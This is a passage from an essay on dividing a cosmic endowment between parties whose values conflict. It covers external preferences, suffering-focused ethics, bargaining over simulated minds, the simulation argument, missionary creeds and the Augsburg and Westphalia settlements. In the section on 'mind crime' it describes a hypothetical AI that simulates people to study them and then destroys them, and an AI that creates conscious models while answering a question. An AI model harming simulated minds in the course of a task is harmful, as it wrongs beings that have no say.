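Another proposal is to leave nosy preferences out of the calculation. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets to enjoy, from external preferences, about what other people get. A white applicant might support a segregated law school because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that a defensible utilitarianism counts only personal preferences.

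A case from the philosopher Bernard Williams shows the appeal of this. In it, a large, prejudiced majority can't stand the presence of a small minority. If we add up everyone's satisfaction, the total may be higher with the minority removed. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that real cases are never so extreme. Chang answers that for any strength of prejudice, a large enough majority will make the total favour removal. With 20 billion galaxies to fill, majorities could easily become that large. A single unusual region might face so many mildly disapproving neighbours that their total displeasure outweighed everything its inhabitants cared about.

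The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out external preferences fails to give equal concern to the people who hold them. It also excludes kind preferences along with cruel ones, so a wish that distant strangers should not suffer would count for nothing in itself. A planner could still protect those strangers by counting their own wish not to suffer. But something without wishes, such as an untouched galaxy, would have no preferences of its own to replace the excluded objection.

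Chang accepts a version of the proposal that still counts moral preferences about one's own life. If an ascetic wants to consume little for moral reasons, nobody should try to correct that. The equivalent settlement would respect a party's moral wishes for its own region but not its wishes for other parties' regions.

This doesn't escape Sen's theorem, because if we ignore what Prude and Lewd want each other to do, the best outcome is that Lewd reads the book, even though both would rather Prude did. Chang therefore lets the Pareto principle take priority. External preferences count when everyone affected agrees on the result, and are ignored when they disagree. On this approach, the mundane party can make a deal with the exotic party about strange minds, but it can't use its disgust to overrule the exotic party.

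A planner with the power to impose a division could follow Chang's advice. In the earlier example with $k = 999$, a planner who ignores the objection would choose full specialisation. But the mundane party still counts its objection, so specialisation is 450 worse for it than an equal split. If the equal split is the baseline, the mundane party will refuse to sign.

The planner can give an objection zero weight because the planner decides what counts, but in a bargain each party decides whether to accept based on all of its values. Telling the mundane party that its preference is nosy gives it no reason to accept a loss of 450. The argument might persuade it to care less about its neighbours' conduct, but the settlement would then work because the party's values had changed, lowering $k$.

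Bargainers can also ignore objections that a planner would take seriously. If a party can't fight, has nothing to trade, and isn't needed for the agreement, the others can settle without it, however good its reasons for objecting.

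## Preventing suffering everywhere: a claim on every region

Most people would like nobody to suffer terribly, and few would exclude suffering in a galaxy that belongs to someone else. They disagree about how much weight this wish should have relative to everything else they want. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) calls moral views "suffering-focused" if they give the reduction of suffering the highest priority. Knutsson and Vinding are mainly concerned with severe suffering rather than discomfort. The category has no sharp boundary. It includes parts of Buddhist ethics, some forms of utilitarianism, and views that combine a duty to reduce suffering with respect for people's lives and autonomy.

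### What each view would want from a neighbour

Negative utilitarians judge acts only by their consequences and give suffering more weight than happiness. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord sorts their views into four kinds. The last column of this table shows what each kind implies for a region someone else owns.

| View | Weight of suffering against happiness | When a neighbour's region is worse than empty space |
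|---|---|---|
| Weak | Suffering counts for more, but enough happiness can outweigh it | When there is too little happiness to make up for the suffering |
| Lexical threshold | No amount of happiness can outweigh suffering past some limit | When the suffering passes the limit, or there is too little happiness to make up for it |
| Lexical | No amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering | When anyone suffers at all |
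| Strict | Only suffering counts | When anyone suffers at all |

A lexical negative utilitarian would prefer a region without suffering to be full of happy people rather than empty, while a strict one would have no preference.

On the weak view, whether a party wants a region populated depends on its exchange rate between suffering and happiness. Ord imagines people who would each accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. A party that weighs suffering 1.5 times as heavily as happiness would value each of them at 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and welcome a region full of them. A party that weighs it three times as heavily would value each at 10 − 15 = −5 and prefer the region empty.

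People who hold the strict view, which Ord calls "absolute", don't usually have an absolute objection. If they add up suffering across individuals, their objection is additive, and they can bargain over it. Their strictness limits which offers would interest them. A neighbour can make up for torture only by reducing suffering somewhere, not by adding happy people.

A few philosophers do come close to an absolute objection. Knutsson and Vinding mention Richard Ryder and Joseph Mendola, who give absolute priority to whoever is worst off and don't add suffering across individuals. Ryder cares about how intensely the worst sufferers suffer, rather than how many of them there are. If torture stopped in 99 galaxies out of 100 and continued unchanged in the last, someone with this view would see hardly any improvement.

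Some people with suffering-focused views think their duty is mainly to relieve suffering in their own community, and they could sign a territorial settlement without much trouble. Others accept limits on what they may gain from a deal. The philosopher Ohlsson argued in 1979 that benefits for people with acceptable lives cannot justify someone else's unbearable suffering. A party that followed this rule probably could not accept a more comfortable region in exchange for tolerating torture in another.

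### Why more territory helps so little

Most parties want galaxies in order to use them. Tomasik observes that negative utilitarians would want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but not a vast amount, because they aren't trying to fill the cosmos with anything. Knutsson and Vinding describe empty space as flawless and peaceful, and think nothing added to it could improve it. Someone who agreed with them would have no reason to build anything in a galaxy they received.

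Such a party can use a galaxy in only two ways. It can keep other people out, or it can trade the galaxy for something it wants. (A weak negative utilitarian has a third use for it, which is to fill it with people whose happiness easily outweighs their suffering.)

A strict negative utilitarian party can reduce suffering only slowly by taking territory and leaving it empty. Suppose the endowment is divided into 100 equal parts, and the party holds 5 of them. Other parties use the remaining 95, and their projects cause one unit of suffering in each. If the strict party doubled its share to 10 parts, total suffering would fall from 95 units to 90, or by about 5%. To halve the suffering this way, it would need more than half of the endowment.

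The cross-region weight $k$ has no finite value for this party, because it gets nothing from its own resources except less suffering. In the earlier example, a mundane party with a $k$ above 9,999 wanted to give up near resources to take back far ones. A strict party would always want to make that trade if owning a place were the only way to prevent suffering there. But the example assumed that the exotic party caused a fixed amount of harm with each unit of resources it used. The amount of suffering often depends on how people carry out their projects.

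### Where the suffering would come from

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), also by Tomasik, lists the main sources of suffering he expects. One is wildlife. Settlers may terraform planets, making them habitable for life from Earth, and may bring wild animals along. Some people also want to seed lifeless worlds with life, a project called directed panspermia. Tomasik thinks panspermia is the greater worry in the long run, because terraforming takes thousands of years, and he expects digital minds, which wouldn't need it, to arrive much sooner.

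The worry about wildlife comes largely from how animals reproduce. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, cites lifetime figures of about 20 offspring for a lioness, 1,000 for a mouse and a million or more for a cod. Since populations don't grow nearly that fast, nearly all the young of the most prolific species die early, often painfully. Their lives may contain more suffering than enjoyment. Mogensen adds that these lives may be only slightly bad, because they are so short and the youngest animals may be barely conscious. Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature.

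A second source is what Tomasik calls suffering subroutines. A civilisation might run learning algorithms on an enormous scale because they are useful, and some might resemble the pain systems in animal brains closely enough to suffer. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can suffer. Tomasik also lists simulations of animals and wars, and sources nobody has thought of yet.

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. Colonists could also relieve suffering, for example by rescuing animals on other planets, which the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". But nobody has found any such animals, and colonists might prefer to leave them alone. Life on a planet's surface also uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run far more minds, so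 total suffering would probably rise unless very few of them suffered. The 70% estimate is one person's judgement and isn't based on a detailed model, but the argument about energy is hard to dismiss.

### Suffering as a by-product and suffering as a requirement

The owner of an algorithm that suffers wants its output and has no use for the suffering. Tomasik compares such suffering to pollution. The economist Ronald Coase argued that polluters and their neighbours can often bargain their way to a solution. Similarly, negative utilitarians could ask other parties to use slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer, and give them stars and planets in return.

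He gives a smaller example in which a company trains robots with an algorithm that works extremely well but hurts them. After a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Most of the suffering stops, and the company keeps the uses it values most.

Some parties want things that can't exist without suffering. A settler who only wants breathable air can introduce plants and leave out the animals, but someone who values wild nature for its own sake may want real predators and prey. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad that there were predators in his woods and would have been less satisfied with robot ones. A party whose religion requires eternal punishment for the wicked would have even fewer ways to get what it wants without suffering.

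The difference shows up in the price. Suppose the other parties in the example with 100 parts can avoid all suffering in any part by giving up a fraction $c$ of what they produce there. The strict party offers them $g$ parts if they will use painless methods in $g/c$ parts. The change costs them $c \times g/c = g$, which is exactly what the new territory brings in, so a slightly better offer would leave them ahead. The amount of suffering left is

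$$95 + g - \frac{g}{c}.$$

If the strict party trades away all five of its parts, the result depends heavily on $c$.

| Output lost by avoiding suffering ($c$) | Suffering left |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (about one part is enough) |
| 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 20% | 75 |
| 50% | 90 |
| 100% | 95 |

When suffering is a by-product that takes few resources to avoid, a party that holds 5% of the endowment can end suffering everywhere and have territory left over. In general, a party can do this whenever $c$ is no larger than its share. If $c$ is 50%, a party that trades away all its territory achieves only as much as it would by doubling its share. When suffering is the whole purpose of a project, $c$ is 100%, and the party does no better by trading its galaxies than by leaving them empty.

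The calculation assumes that the other parties don't care about the suffering. Most people do, so they might accept less compensation, or even change their methods without any. But someone who expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by using painless methods, or to threaten to cause suffering that they otherwise wouldn't have caused.

### Whether caring about distant galaxies resolves the conflict

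The mundane and exotic parties come from the essay *Stratified Utopia*, which proposes giving nearby resources to mundane values and distant ones to exotic values. A commenter objected that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". One person may see the natural world as a pit of suffering, while another thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be a kind of torture. The commenter didn't believe the two could compromise.

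The essay's author replied that the proposal depends on which values people hold. People who see nature as full of suffering, such as Tomasik, tend to care about the total amount of suffering and about the very long run, so distant resources matter far more to them than Earth does. The author admitted having no good answer for someone whose only wish was to have no suffering on Earth, but thought such people were rare. The commenter answered that Tomasik and people who value nature for its own sake both exist, so somebody will lose out in any future.

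The author's reply helps with the commenter's own example, as long as the nature lovers stay near home. Suppose they keep the Milky Way wild and no other galaxy contains any suffering. Someone who cares about the total amount of suffering would have to tolerate it in one galaxy out of about 20 billion, and might well accept that in exchange for guarantees about the rest. The deal fails if the nature lovers want wilderness on every suitable planet.

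The reply is much weaker when other parties will be using the distant galaxies. A total utilitarian wants to use those galaxies, while a negative utilitarian wants no one to suffer there. The essay's argument relies on each resource going to whoever values it most, which works when the parties want different places, but here both care most about the same galaxies. If the total utilitarians get them, whether anyone suffers there depends on what the total utilitarians do, and owning Earth would not compensate the negative utilitarians for that. If the negative utilitarians get them and leave them unused, the total utilitarians lose nearly everything they wanted.

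So no choice of border settles the matter, although an agreement about methods might. The outermost regions in the essay contain blissful minds or matter with no minds, and neither involves suffering. The negative utilitarians could let others have those galaxies if they were confident that the construction and computing didn't involve suffering either.

### Objections to the stricter views

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a strict negative utilitarian, who wants only to minimise suffering, would support destroying the world, because even a violent end would involve less suffering than letting life continue. Such a person, with enough power, might prefer killing the inhabitants of other regions to reaching a settlement with them.

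Knutsson and Vinding reply that classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, are at least as open to this charge, since they might have to approve of killing everyone painfully to make room for a happier population. Vinding adds in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022) that classical utilitarianism would justify any amount of extreme suffering if it made enough very happy people even happier. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that even Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism.

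These replies may compare the theories fairly, but they wouldn't reassure the neighbours. Knutsson and Vinding's more useful reply is that many suffering-focused people also believe in rights or duties that forbid killing. A party like that could be a safe neighbour even if it thought an empty universe would be best.

Tomasik argues that suffering reducers have little chance of stopping colonisation, because the people who keep developing technology will hold most of the world's power. He thinks suffering reducers would do better to accept colonisation in return for stronger safeguards, and that they should not be the first to stop cooperating. This practical reason for restraint is persuasive while they are weak, but it would not protect other parties if a strict party ever became strong enough to win.

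Critics of the lexical view usually point to very small harms. The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects that a negative utilitarian would rather create nothing than create billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache. Ord imagines a paradise where someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and argues that a lexical negative utilitarian would reduce everyone there to a life of muzak and potatoes to prevent it.

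Knutsson and Vinding doubt that such artificial choices tell us much about real priorities. *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ* also points out that most suffering-focused views don't treat mild suffering as extremely important. Someone who did treat it that way would find almost any inhabited region worse than empty space. They could still gain from a deal that reduced suffering, but their neighbours could fully satisfy them only by leaving.

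A party might avoid this by setting a threshold, so that it ignores toothaches and objects only to something like torture. Ord argues against thresholds using a long chain of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, in which each is barely distinguishable from the next. If each step makes the pain only finitely less bad, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh it. Someone who believes in a threshold must therefore accept a sudden jump in badness between two pains that feel almost the same.

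That is awkward in a moral theory but less so in an agreement, because laws draw somewhat arbitrary lines all the time. A settlement could forbid suffering above a certain intensity. But neighbours might then allow suffering right up to that limit, which would bother anyone who thinks suffering just below it is nearly as bad.

Mogensen shows that the threshold view is also hard to avoid. His argument starts from two judgements that many people share:

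1. Enough lives of unbroken agony are worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living.
2. Enough lives that are just barely not worth living can outweigh any number of wonderful lives.

For any number of wonderful lives, the second judgement implies that adding them along with some number $n$ of slightly bad lives makes the world worse. The first judgement implies that the lives of agony are worse than those $n$ slightly bad lives. So adding the wonderful lives along with the lives of agony also makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives there are. The argument assumes that "better than" is transitive, and that the value of adding people doesn't depend on who else exists.

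This conclusion seems to make extinction desirable, so Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept it. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. If it took ten billion lives of agony to outweigh everything good, one such life per billion billion people would be enough. That is one for every two reachable galaxies. A party with this view would prefer a settled universe to an empty one only if every region had extremely reliable safeguards.

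One way to avoid this problem is to reject the second judgement and hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Someone who held this view could accept a neighbour's wilderness if the lives of wild animals were only slightly bad and enough people somewhere had excellent lives, but they could still object to torture.

Weak negative utilitarians avoid thresholds, but Ord doubts that their view makes sense, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. In a short video, Benthamite suggests creating one by comparing the happiest brain that could be made from a fixed number of particles with the brain that would suffer most, made from the same number. A weak negative utilitarian can then claim that the second brain is, say, twice as bad as the first is good. This unit would suit a settlement well, since the parties are dividing matter.

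Ord's main objection applies to all four views. People willingly accept some suffering for something better, as when they sprint for a bus to avoid missing a play. Even if everyone involved is better off by their own standards, a negative utilitarian may have to judge the result worse. Other parties would find it hard to coexist with a neighbour that objected to their lives on these grounds.

One possible answer comes from Knutsson and Vinding, who defend their own view partly by arguing that severe suffering is especially serious when the victim finds it unbearable or hasn't agreed to it. A party that objected only to severe suffering without consent could leave its neighbours free to climb mountains, fast or train for marathons. It would still object if wild animals in their regions suffered severely, because on Knutsson and Vinding's account a victim who can't consent hasn't consented.

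## Objections to particular simulations

Much of the suffering that worries Tomasik would take place inside computers, where borders are least useful. Real forests need a planet that can support them, but the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that close to 100% of planets might be convertible into computers that could simulate suffering wildlife.

Simulations also weaken the link between the size of a region and the harm done there. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. They also tentatively claim that subjective time depends on computing speed, so a computer that runs twice as fast fits twice as much experience into an hour. A small region full of fast computers could therefore contain more suffering than a large one full of wild animals. The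 region's owner could create, imprison and kill digital minds without anyone outside seeing it.

*Stratified Utopia* places virtual worlds in distant regions, partly because mundane values concern physical matter more than computation. It also sketches a dystopian version in which some of those regions contain "simulated hells". Putting these hells far away would not satisfy someone who objects to them anywhere in the universe.

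People could object to the same simulation for different reasons. Suppose the exotic party plans to rerun the First World War on computers in its own galaxy to learn how wars start, reconstructing the soldiers from letters and service records. One neighbour objects that the soldiers will suffer. Another says his great-grandfather never agreed to be simulated. A third finds it repugnant to restage a slaughter, even if the simulated soldiers feel nothing. A fourth worries that if civilisations run such simulations, she may be living in one herself.

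### Harm to the minds inside

Bostrom calls harm to minds inside a computation "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of his 2014 book, gives the example of an AI that has no wish to hurt anyone but simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains how this could happen by accident. The most accurate way to predict someone may be to model them in such detail that the model is itself a person. Even reading the directions on a toaster oven involves working out what the writer meant, so Yudkowsky thinks ordinary tasks could lead a powerful AI to model minds. It might consider many possible versions of each person, so the victims could far outnumber the people who actually exist.

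He accepts that a very capable AI might not need to simulate anyone in full. It could work with probabilities over many possible people instead. But an efficient model might still do enough of what a brain does to be conscious.

Yudkowsky also imagines parts of a program that are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor pain. A computer might create and delete them in huge numbers without any of them suffering. A strict negative utilitarian would not object to this, but someone who thinks conscious beings have a right not to be deleted would.

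In the rerun war, the simulated soldier is the one with a complaint, and the neighbour objects on his behalf. Her objection is additive if it grows with the number of victims, and absolute if she won't accept even one. Bostrom and Shulman think limited harm to computer characters might be justified where we could permissibly treat humans or animals the same way. Such cases may be rarer with digital minds, they say, because the same goals may be easier to achieve without suffering.

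In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) roughly estimates a 60% chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds become feasible, provided nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do, he thinks there is a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that anyone inside is conscious, and a 60% chance that people will intentionally simulate conscious minds on a large scale. Both could happen. He puts the chance of a ban that humans enforce everywhere at only about 5%. These are one person's guesses, but an absolute objector should find the low chance of a ban discouraging.

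### Simulating a person without consent

A simulation can wrong someone even if nobody in it suffers. Suppose the reconstructed great-grandfather spends the war comfortably behind the lines. The real man may still have hated the idea of strangers replaying his private thoughts, and that complaint doesn't depend on whether the simulated man is conscious. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, if it built an accurate model of their inner life from their public behaviour.

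If the model is conscious, it has its own grounds to object. Yudkowsky points out that a model can be a person without being the person it represents. The simulated soldier never agreed to be in an experiment, even if the original soldier would have. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it, and they say digital minds may need protection from abuses such as involuntary copying.

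Consent is a weak safeguard, however. Nobody can ask a mind whether it wants to exist before creating it, and its maker could design it to say yes afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman describe an unusually compliant individual who makes many copies of itself because employers want compliant workers. The copies become an exploited underclass, even though all of them have consented. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

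They also think a replica could arguably benefit a dead person. If so, the same reconstruction might fulfil one soldier's wishes and violate another's.

This objection is usually absolute, because each person who refuses wants no copies of themselves at all. But it rules out very few simulations. A neighbour who is happy to invent characters could respect the refusal of ten billion people and give up almost nothing. Only a party that wants accurate history, or those particular people, would lose much. So an absolute objection is not always an obstacle to a settlement.

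Harm and lack of consent give someone a complaint about how others treat *him*, whereas mere dislike of a neighbour's conduct does not. On Dworkin's distinction, a man's wish not to be copied and a simulated soldier's wish not to suffer are both personal preferences. The soldier's complaint would remain even if every neighbour stopped caring. The exotic party can't dismiss it by saying that the galaxy is theirs, because owning a region doesn't obviously give anyone rights over the people in it.

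The soldier has no part in the negotiations because he doesn't exist yet and has nothing to trade. A bargain will protect him only if some party with power cares enough to insist on that protection.

### Objecting to the simulation itself

Some people would object to the rerun even if none of the soldiers were conscious. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that a show of deliberate cruelty could be objectionable even if nobody suffers, because it affronts dignity or because of what it symbolises.

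Others might object to creating a certain kind of mind. Forethought mentions digital servants, whom people might create for their own benefit even if the servants' lives were bad. If the servants are miserable, this is a case of harm. Even if they love serving and would choose it again, someone could still think it degrading to make a mind like that. Bostrom and Shulman, however, think designing AIs to have specific motivations is not usually wrong, though particular ways of doing it may be.

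Here the complaint belongs to an outsider, since nobody inside has one. It can be additive or absolute.

Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. The danger is greater if the majority can ban something without identifying a victim. *Stratified Utopia* describes an outer region that might contain vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria, which it calls "shrimp on heroin". Many people would find this faintly disgusting, but a total utilitarian might think it the best possible use of a galaxy, and would lose a great deal if faint disgust were enough to forbid it.

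### Evidence that we live in a simulation

Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three claims is true. As Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, sets them out, the claims are:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

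The step that matters for a settlement is the one from how many people are simulated to how confident you should be that you are one of them. If a fraction $x$ of all the people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no other information about which of them you are, your confidence that you live in one should be $x$.

Suppose the exotic party decides to rerun the century in which the parties sign their settlement. It runs that century $n$ times, with a copy of everyone then alive, and nobody inside can tell. For each real signatory there are $n$ simulated ones, so a signatory who accepts the argument should think the chance of being in a simulation is

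$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With one rerun, the probability that a signatory is in a rerun is 50%. With nine it is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%. This probability depends on how many people in the signatories' position ever exist, so permitting the reruns would change the signatories' evidence before any rerun started.

Signatories who have just divided 20 billion galaxies might reasonably object to being given a reason to doubt that those galaxies exist. Saad argues that the risk of our universe being a simulation that gets shut down is neglected, and that it weakens the case for trying to improve the very long-term future. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who reasons that many simulations may end early, so people who might be in one should care less about humanity's future and live more for today.

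Anyone whose life resembles the simulated ones, wherever they live, can object that reruns raise the chance that they are in a simulation themselves. This objection isn't additive, because each extra rerun raises that chance by less than the one before. Cutting 99 reruns to nine removes 91% of them but lowers the chance only from 99% to 90%. Someone who objects on these grounds therefore behaves much like an absolute objector until very few reruns are left.

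This objection is also the weakest of the four. In *Are You a Sim?*, Brian Weatherson argues that if you have particular information about whether you belong to some group, you should go by that and not by how common the group is. Bostrom's principle applies only when you have no information about which observer you are. People who travel between galaxies don't need to worry that they are in simulations of 1914, so the exotic party could answer much of the objection by simulating only lives unlike the objectors' own.

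A ban would also cover only one civilisation. Tomasik notes that others may run simulations, for example to study how life begins on various planets. Our agreeing to a ban might be some evidence that civilisations like ours tend to do so, but he thinks a similar argument about space colonisation is probably weak. Harris reports that Bostrom puts the chance that we live in a simulation at about 20%, and that the philosopher David Chalmers puts it at about 25%. Someone who shares either estimate could lower it by no more than 25 percentage points, even if they were completely reassured that we don't live in a simulation.

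### Changing the simulation

The exotic party could alter its reruns to meet some of these objections. Bostrom and Shulman think contented digital actors could permissibly play suffering characters, just as human actors do. They make an exception for a kind of method acting in which the actor's mind contains a model of the character so detailed that the model suffers while the actor feels fine. They would also accept characters that imitate suffering without being conscious, if such characters are possible.

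The table shows which complaints would remain if the exotic party reran the signatories' own century, wars included.

| Who is in the simulation | Harm | Lack of consent | Wrong in itself | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious copies of real people | Remains | Remains, for originals and copies | Remains | Remains |
| Conscious invented people | Remains | Remains, for the invented people | Remains | Remains |
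| Willing actors playing real people | Met | Remains, for the real people | Remains | Met, because the actors know they are acting |
| Unconscious imitations of real people | Met | Remains, for the real people | Remains | Met, because nobody inside has experiences |

The neighbour who finds restaging the war repugnant would object unless the simulation were cancelled. Everyone else would accept it if it used unconscious imitations of invented people, as long as the parties agreed that they were unconscious.

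### Agreeing on a rule but not on what breaks it

Suppose the parties agree that no region may contain simulated suffering. The exotic party then reruns the First World War with virtual soldiers and cavalry horses. Everyone accepts that the soldiers are unconscious, but each horse is a learning program with damage sensors that reduce its reward. According to Bostrom and Shulman, existing learning algorithms could make such an animal plan to avoid injury, cradle a hurt limb and search for virtual painkillers. Scientists use these kinds of behaviour to identify pain in real animals.

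The mundane party says that the horses are in pain and that the exotic party has broken the rule. The exotic party replies that a program can behave as the horses do without the internal features that make pain feel bad. Both sides are sincere, and letting inspectors read the code wouldn't settle the dispute, because the parties agree about what the code does.

Their theories of consciousness may differ greatly. Bostrom and Shulman believe a silicon computer can be conscious if it runs the right computations. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living brain would say no computer simulation could break the rule. At the other extreme, Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories, read literally, imply that very simple software is conscious to some degree.

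They favour something closer to global workspace theory, on which a mental state is conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once, or higher-order theories, on which a mind must represent its own states. They reject integrated information theory because it allows a system to be highly conscious whatever its psychological abilities. The horses could count as conscious on one of these theories but not another.

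If the mundane party's objection is additive, the two parties can bargain without agreeing on whether the horses feel pain. Suppose the mundane party would give up 100 units of utility to get rid of horses it knew were in pain. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that they are, it would give up to 30 units. The exotic party, which is sure the horses feel nothing, can agree to replace learning horses with scripted ones if what it gets in return is worth more to it than the difference between them.

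Doubt is much harder for an absolute objector to live with. If 100 different programs each have an independent 1% chance of containing suffering, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 500 programs it is over 99%. She would have to oppose nearly all complicated computing. (If the doubts all depend on one question, such as whether silicon can be conscious at all, they aren't independent, and the chance stays near 1% however many programs there are.)

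Yudkowsky proposes a test called a nonperson predicate, which classifies a program as either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may put any number of harmless programs in the "don't know" category, but it must never clear a program that is a person. A test that cleared nothing would meet this standard but be useless, so a good one must also clear complicated programs that people need. Yudkowsky doubts that this will be easy. Even a simulation of gravity, if large enough, could contain masses arranged to work as a computer, and that computer could be running a person.

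The parties would also have to choose a default for the "don't know" programs. They could forbid these programs, which would favour the objector, or allow them until someone proves that they suffer, which would favour the owner. Because most of the endowment may end up as computers, this choice could matter more than where the borders go.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that advanced AI might one day arbitrate factual disputes like this. If each side is confident that it is right, both have a reason to support better methods of inquiry before anyone knows which side will win. If the exotic party is sure that its horses feel nothing, it should be willing to agree now to abide by later discoveries.

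The inquiry might itself do harm, though. Yudkowsky warns that an AI asked to predict what we would say about consciousness after a thousand years of thought might create conscious models of us to answer. Even if the parties eventually agreed that the horses feel something, they might still disagree about whether a horse's pain matters enough to stop the war.

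## Values that aim to convert others or to spread

A missionary wants the people in the next region to change their minds, whereas a neighbour who objects to horses suffering will be content once the horses are gone. The missionary's creed includes the claim that it is true, or right, for everyone, so he counts it as a loss when people anywhere reject it or have never heard of it.

Missionaries usually see themselves as acting for the convert's sake. In *Letter Concerning Toleration*, his 1689 plea for religious freedom, John Locke writes that every man has an immortal soul that can be eternally happy or miserable, and that charitable efforts to lead others out of error are a Christian's greatest duty. To someone who believes this, leaving a distant galaxy alone means abandoning the people there.

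Some political movements have had the same kind of aim. Forethought mentions Britain's pressure on other countries to give up slavery, and the spread of democratic values to Germany and Japan after the Second World War. An abolitionist would say that a slave's claim to freedom doesn't depend on whose territory he lives in. Most people now agree, so zealots aren't the only people who want everyone to share a value.

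Nozick called people with the most demanding version of these values "imperialistic utopians". Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* quotes him describing their aim as "the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community". A territorial settlement offers them little, because its purpose is to let several patterns continue.

### What a missionary party could ask for

Some missionaries want everyone to have a chance to hear their message. A settlement could provide this by letting each region receive broadcasts or visitors, which would use very few resources compared with those of a galaxy. A party that wants only this should be satisfied once everyone has had a fair chance to hear the message, even if everyone rejects it.

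Other missionaries want people to believe. No treaty can guarantee this, because a neighbour can't hand over its inhabitants' sincere beliefs as it can hand over stars. How badly a settlement serves such a party depends on how the party measures success. If it wants as many believers as possible, it can fill its own region with them, and it will trade for more territory like anyone else. If it minds each unbeliever, it has an additive objection to populated regions elsewhere and would rather they were empty. If it cares about the share of people who believe, and every region is equally crowded, a party with 1% of the endowment starts with about 1% of people as believers, and doubling its territory only raises that to about 2%.

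Still others want rival worship to stop. A neighbour could comply without changing its beliefs, and soldiers could force it to, but it would have to give up what it may value most. Those who object to rival worship often consider even one temple to a false god an offence, wherever it stands. If two parties each demand that the other stop its worship, no division will satisfy both.

### Why similar creeds may have less to trade

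Forethought adds Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, to its example of Annie and Bob, who believe in different gods. MacAskill and Moorhouse think Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, even though she seems to have more in common with Bob. They call this a "narcissism of small differences" effect.

For example, suppose there are 100 planets. Annie scores 1 for each planet covered in temples to her god, and Claudia scores 1 for each planet left wild. If they take 50 planets each and each uses her half only for her own values, each scores 50. But Annie's god might accept worship in a forest. If a wild planet with a few shrines is worth 0.8 to Annie and 0.9 to Claudia, they can run all 100 planets that way and score 80 and 90. Such a planet is a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores well on both sets of values.

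Annie and Bob have no such option, because an act of worship honours one god or the other. If they split every planet equally, each gets 50 again.

Conversion works out similarly. Claudia could take up Annie's religion and keep her forests, while Bob would have to abandon his god.

Small gains from trade don't always mean a bad outcome, though. If Annie thinks worship of Bob's god is 60% as good as worship of her own, an even division gives her 50 from her own planets and 30 from his, for a total of 80 without any trade. If she instead sees his worship as an insult, so that his planets count for −30, she ends up with 20. A similar creed can therefore be the best or the worst one to share the universe with, depending on whether its differences seem like small errors or betrayals.

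### Two attempts to divide Germany between churches

In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire, a federation of mostly German states, each thought that all Christians should belong to one church. After two wars, they agreed in 1555 to divide the territory (German History in Documents and Images, *The Religious Peace of Augsburg*). The Peace of Westphalia replaced much of that treaty in 1648, after the Thirty Years' War.

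| | Augsburg, 1555 | Westphalia, 1648 |
|---|---|---|
| Creeds included | Catholic and Lutheran | Catholic, Lutheran and Reformed (Calvinist) |
| What decides public worship | The ruler's religion | Largely, what people practised there in 1624 |
| Subjects who disagree | Conform or emigrate | Worship at home, attend services nearby, or emigrate |
| Bishops who change faith | Catholic bishops lose their lands | Bishops of either faith lose their lands |
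| Religious disputes in the Diet (the imperial assembly) | Majority vote | Agreement between the two sides |

Neither side gave up its universal aim. At Augsburg they called the arrangement provisional and promised to keep seeking reunion, but agreed that the peace would stay in force even if reunion never came. They could sign because the treaty postponed the question of who was right.

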